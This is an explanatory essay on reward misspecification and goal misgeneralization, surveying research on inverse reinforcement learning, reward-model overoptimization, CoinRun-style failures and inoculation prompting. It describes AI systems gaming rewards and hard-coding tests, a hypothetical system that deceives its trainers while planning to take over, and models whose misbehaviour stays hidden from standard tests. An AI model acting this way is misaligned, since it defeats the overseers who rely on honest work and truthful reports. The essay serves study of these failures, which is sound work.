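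One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect things they haven't thought of. Another remedy is to check regularly and update the proxy. In the example, a designer who checked often enough could stop the system near 20.

Updating works in the model if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. If the system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the two remedies together lead to the best possible state, again assuming the system can leave the omitted attributes alone.

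### Learning from people who make mistakes

Designers can also infer a reward from people's behavior instead of writing one, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a model of how people choose. In one common model, people always choose optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, they pick each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they usually choose well and their mistakes are random. Neither model accounts for the systematic mistakes that real people also make.

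Suppose a commuter passes a bakery every morning. A pastry is worth +3 now and −5 in later health, or −2 overall, and walking past is worth 0. The commuter gives later effects only half their weight, so the pastry seems to them to be worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Under a Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, they buy one on 62% of mornings. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers from the 62% that a pastry is worth +0.5. Observing more mornings makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the true value of −2.

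A better model of the commuter can help. Suppose the commuter can also order a day ahead. Both effects then lie in the future, so the commuter counts each at half, values the pastry at −1, and orders one only 27% of the time. Halving both effects doesn't change which is larger, so an algorithm that allows for this impatience can infer that the pastry does more harm than good. Researchers have built algorithms that infer such biases and people's preferences together.

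But this treats the decision made a day ahead as the better guide to what the commuter wants. Someone else could conclude from the same purchases that the commuter enjoys being spontaneous.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity is general. The paper splits behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The same purchases fit a commuter who wants pastries and chooses well, one who hates pastries but always acts against their own preferences, and one who wants nothing and acts from habit. Even knowing what the commuter would do in every situation would not show which description is correct.

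Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Absurd explanations like the last two have programs about as short as any can be, while a realistic account of human biases needs a long one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

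An algorithm therefore needs normative assumptions, for example about which actions count as mistakes. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. The theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but it leaves open how well an algorithm could do with good assumptions.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how wrong an algorithm's assumptions about human behavior can be before it infers the wrong reward. An algorithm that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers a reward with the correct optimal policies, provided that people choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. To rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β, the parameter for how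 strongly people favor better actions. None of the standard behavioral models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world.

In these results, even a tiny error counts as a failure. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the size of the error and find that even very mild misspecification can make it very large.

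Hong and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful. They show that the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the human model if the data clearly favour one reward over all others nearby. Skalse and Abate object that many rewards usually fit the data equally well. They also reject numerical distance as a measure of the error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. These objections weaken the guarantee, but worst-case theorems don't show how large the errors usually are with real people.

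### Reward models and overoptimization

In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of outputs and has errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing a language model increasingly hard against a reward model.

Human judgments are expensive, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. The paper trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments. It then optimized a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

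The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The KL divergence measures how far the chosen answers are from the model's ordinary ones. It is the average, over chosen answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new procedure is to produce an answer than the original model. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

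R = d(a − bd),

where a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10.

These numbers only illustrate the curve's shape. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The experiments stopped at 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. Smaller reward models had a larger b, so their curves turned down sooner. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

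For reinforcement learning, the formula that fit best was R = d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Two results were less expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning also worked no better than stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. The experiment leaves out any gap between people's judgments and what they want. Such a gap appeared in an earlier project, where a simulated robot hand fooled the people judging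 it by learning to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. In Beigi and colleagues' 2026 coding experiment, success on the complete tests also rose and then collapsed.

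Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original work, which had found no clear rule for the effect of more preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. According to their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Since √K is d, this agrees with the early, nearly straight part of the 2022 best-of-n curve. The new part is the ceiling set by the data, which rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. A developer with more data can therefore allow more optimization, but only a little more.

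The formula fitted the peak rewards closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model trained on noise-free judgments. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgments or by training a policy.

They also cite work from 2023 to 2025 on reducing overoptimization by combining several reward models or by scoring answers pessimistically when the reward is uncertain. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) say that combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

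Another option is to collect new judgments during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold reward. With b = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 0.7. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds.

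## Where reward misspecification ends and goal misgeneralization begins

Even if one of these methods recovered the intended objective perfectly, the trained system might not pursue it. Different goals can lead to the same reward in training but to different behaviour in a new situation. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system competently pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. Introductory courses on AI safety teach it as the counterpart of reward misspecification.

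BlueDot Impact's online course *AI Alignment* (2023) covers reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization in separate units. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of the MIT student group MAIA, puts the first in a week on "outer alignment" and the second in a week on "inner alignment". Outer misalignment is a gap between the intended and the specified objective, and inner misalignment is a gap between the specified objective and what the system learned to pursue. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo, who originally designed the BlueDot course, treats reward misspecification as a synonym for outer misalignment and goal misgeneralization as a synonym for inner misalignment.

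But MAIA's reading lists for *Week 2*, on outer alignment, and *Week 3*, on inner alignment, both include Anthropic's 2025 research on models that learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved more broadly.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had earned as much in training as going for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

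An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a loss of skill, not a wrong goal. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment. Either the agent is optimizing some reward function R, or it is following a fixed rule d with no goal behind it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) P(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization when its test reward is low and, on average, its behaviour is more probable under a model of an agent pursuing a goal (p_agent) than under a model of a device without one (p_device). Any behaviour fits some reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for human choices, so whether a policy meets this definition depends on P(R), the prior probability of each goal.

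*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. One of its examples was found by accident. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own penalties. Training had included an extra objective for predicting the bot's position, but no reward for following it.

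Goal misgeneralization also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which the model first had to ask for the unknown values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?"

In these cases, the feedback was correct but *underspecified*, meaning it fit more than one goal. More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

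### A quiz about pull requests

CoinRun is easy to tell apart from the racing boat, whose reward was plainly wrong. Rohin Shah later posed a harder case to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In it, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each request and merge the useful ones, and the system gets a reward for each merge. The programmers judge correctly throughout training, but after deployment the system builds farms where people have to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

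In a longer version of the story, the system noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the long version inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the long version only adds information to the short one. If the long version is clearly inner misalignment, the short one must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

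Shah suggests that people may say "outer" when a description is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the system's thinking. The researchers quickly changed their minds after discussing the quiz, so Shah is less sure they would be confused if they had time to think.

### Judging by the score in the new situation

Ngo's first test is to apply the original reward function to the bad behaviour in the new situation. If competent but unwanted behaviour scores highly, the reward was misspecified, and if it scores badly, the goal misgeneralized. The boat earned points by circling, while the CoinRun agent earned nothing by running past the coin, so the test classifies the first as reward misspecification and the second as goal misgeneralization, as expected.

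The quiz has no such answer, because the story doesn't specify the reward function. If it rewards any click on the merge button, the farms score very well and the reward was misspecified. If it rewards code that a programmer would judge useful, the farms score badly and the goal misgeneralized. Both functions give the same reward for every pull request in training, and knowing the system's secret plan doesn't help to choose between them.

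The same problem can arise in a simple maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow things, so whether the agent failed depends on which the designers wanted. Ngo acknowledges this difficulty and adds that it is greatest when training and deployment differ most, which he considers the most worrying cases.

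In another objection, which Shah accepted, a commenter on the quiz argued that a reward the system never received cannot have influenced it. One version of CoinRun could give a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and another could give 10 for reaching the end of the level. As long as the coin is at the end, both versions give the same rewards at the same moments, so training with the same random seed produces the same network. If we then move the coin, the network runs past it in both versions. By Ngo's first criterion, one version is goal misgeneralization and the other is reward misspecification, even though the networks are identical.

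### Judging by the feedback in training

Another criterion is based only on what happened in training. A failure is outer misalignment if the feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. Shah sees a practical advantage in this because each label suggests a remedy. Developers can correct bad feedback, but if the feedback was already good, they need more varied training situations or a learner that generalizes differently.

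The difficulty is defining good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and only those, the programmers in the quiz gave good feedback, and both versions are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the long version is outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to deceive them. The short version is then ambiguous, since it doesn't include the system's reasons. Neither definition gives the answers most of the researchers gave.

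It can also be hard to reconstruct the feedback a model actually received. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always right, and this would make the advice a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One InstructGPT author guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

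Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the distinction for systems whose reward depends only on outward behaviour. Such a system can go wrong because it did the wrong thing and was rewarded anyway, or because it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. In the second case, changing the reward for outward behaviour would only make things worse, so it matters which happened. On this view, both versions of the quiz are inner misalignment.

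However, Byrnes thinks that training an advanced AI on outward behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the terms stop being meaningful once the reward also depends on the system's thoughts. If developers learn to penalize a network's internal activity, more failures will count as outer misalignment, but Ngo regards that as progress because such failures are easier to see and fix.

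### Judging by the main cause

Ngo's refinement classifies a failure by whether it came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from the learner's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. One possible measure is how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is outer misalignment if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and inner misalignment if the learner tended so strongly to misbehave that changing the rewards would hardly have helped.

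This gives at least a consistent answer to the quiz. A system that writes good code in order to deceive gives the programmers no bad code to penalize, so changing the rewards for code would probably not have stopped it. The long version therefore describes inner misalignment, while the short version doesn't give enough information to decide.

CoinRun shows that the training environment is another possible cause, besides rewards and biases. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels changed the environment but not the reward function or the learning algorithm. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023), a student's final project for an AI safety course, therefore adds the environment as a third possible cause.

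The essay discusses a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders exploited a physics bug to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. People usually call this reward misspecification, because the hiders earned reward for it. The designers could have penalized the trick or fixed the physics, so there is no obvious reason to call either the reward or the physics the main cause. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the choice by counting the environment as part of the specification.

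The essay is less convincing when it suggests that a speed bonus might have helped in CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level, so running right would have earned the bonus too. Still, the essay's general point is sound. Ngo grants that rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does, and Shah notes that a failure often has no single root cause.

### Planning with the terms, or without them

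Shah concludes against trying to sort every failure into one of the two categories. The boat and CoinRun are clear cases, but many other failures are mixtures of both. Shah finds the distinction more useful for structuring a plan: decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, then look for new situations in which the system would behave badly and fix that behavior. Even then, Shah prefers to talk about the quality of feedback and the range of training data rather than "outer" and "inner".

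Alex Turner objects to the usual plan in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). The plan, as Turner describes it, is to capture what people want very precisely in a loss function (the score that training minimizes), train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner considers the first step extremely hard and unnecessary. Loss functions "chisel circuits" into a network, meaning they strengthen the computations that led to rewarded behaviour, so a reward can be useful without describing the goal. For example, a parent can teach a child to share by praising it now and then, even though "whatever earns praise" is a poor definition of kindness.

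If training strengthens the computations behind an answer, rewarding only good answers could still teach a model a bad habit. Checking only whether the rewards are correct would miss this risk.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

In August 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner tested this with coding problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by handling the wrong one as a special case, which counted as cheating.

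The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, had a language model screen out the cheating ones, and searched the rest by hand for any it had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions, either with the original instruction, as in standard training, or with it removed.

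The model cheated less on new problems of the same kind after standard training, but more than before after training without the instruction, even though every solution it had trained on was honest. GPT-4o, trained on the same solutions without the instruction, also cheated more. The cheating rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini started high and fell, but in all four models, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

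The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. It mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. Training may therefore have reinforced thinking about the tests along with the honest solutions.

Some readers found the result less surprising for this reason. One expected most of the effect to disappear if the model trained on the solutions without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, but the study did not include it. The study also covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not think this mechanism explained cheating by leading models at the time.

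The experiment is hard to classify by any of the three criteria. A reward for honest solutions would score the cheating badly, which suggests goal misgeneralization, but the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so the model faced no new kind of situation. The feedback was good if only the solutions count, but not if the reasoning counts too. The main cause is also unclear, because the prompt made the difference.

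### Flawed solutions that taught less cheating

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did almost the reverse, keeping flawed training examples but changing the prompts to ask for the flaw. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later hard-coded less often under ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the hard-coding, so training does less to make it a general habit.

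The method also helped when the training labels were correct but ambiguous. The researchers trained Llama 3 to score restaurant reviews, using a selection in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. As with the coin in CoinRun, a feature that had accompanied the right answer in training now misled the model. Describing the pattern in the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy.

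*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training reinforces them under a more tolerant one. This reduced test-passing tricks and deception without changing the reward. The experiment with the 146 honest solutions reverses the two prompts.

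The prompts paired with training examples can thus make good examples teach more cheating and bad examples teach less. What a system learns also depends on the model being trained, not just the quality of the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models trained on some coding exploits readily generalized to others, while Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to cheat.

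Inoculation prompting requires developers to know which behaviour they want to prevent, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how well it works. In an experiment on models flattering users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Longer training may weaken the effect, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

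In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the bad behaviour can also stay hidden. They trained models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or obvious lies, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. With inoculation, the models behaved well on standard tests, but they misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers or when the examples included reasoning.

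These limits matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training some Claude models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites further findings from 2026 that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that part of its effect comes from using any fixed prompt in training.

Africa and Holmes also try to stop users from bringing the behaviour back. They replace the English instruction with a new token, which they remove before deployment so that nobody can type it. In their main tests, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after a standard form of inoculation, but at most 8% after theirs. Their method failed to prevent flattery and harassment, and where it did work, they found it had hidden the harmful behaviour rather than deleted it.
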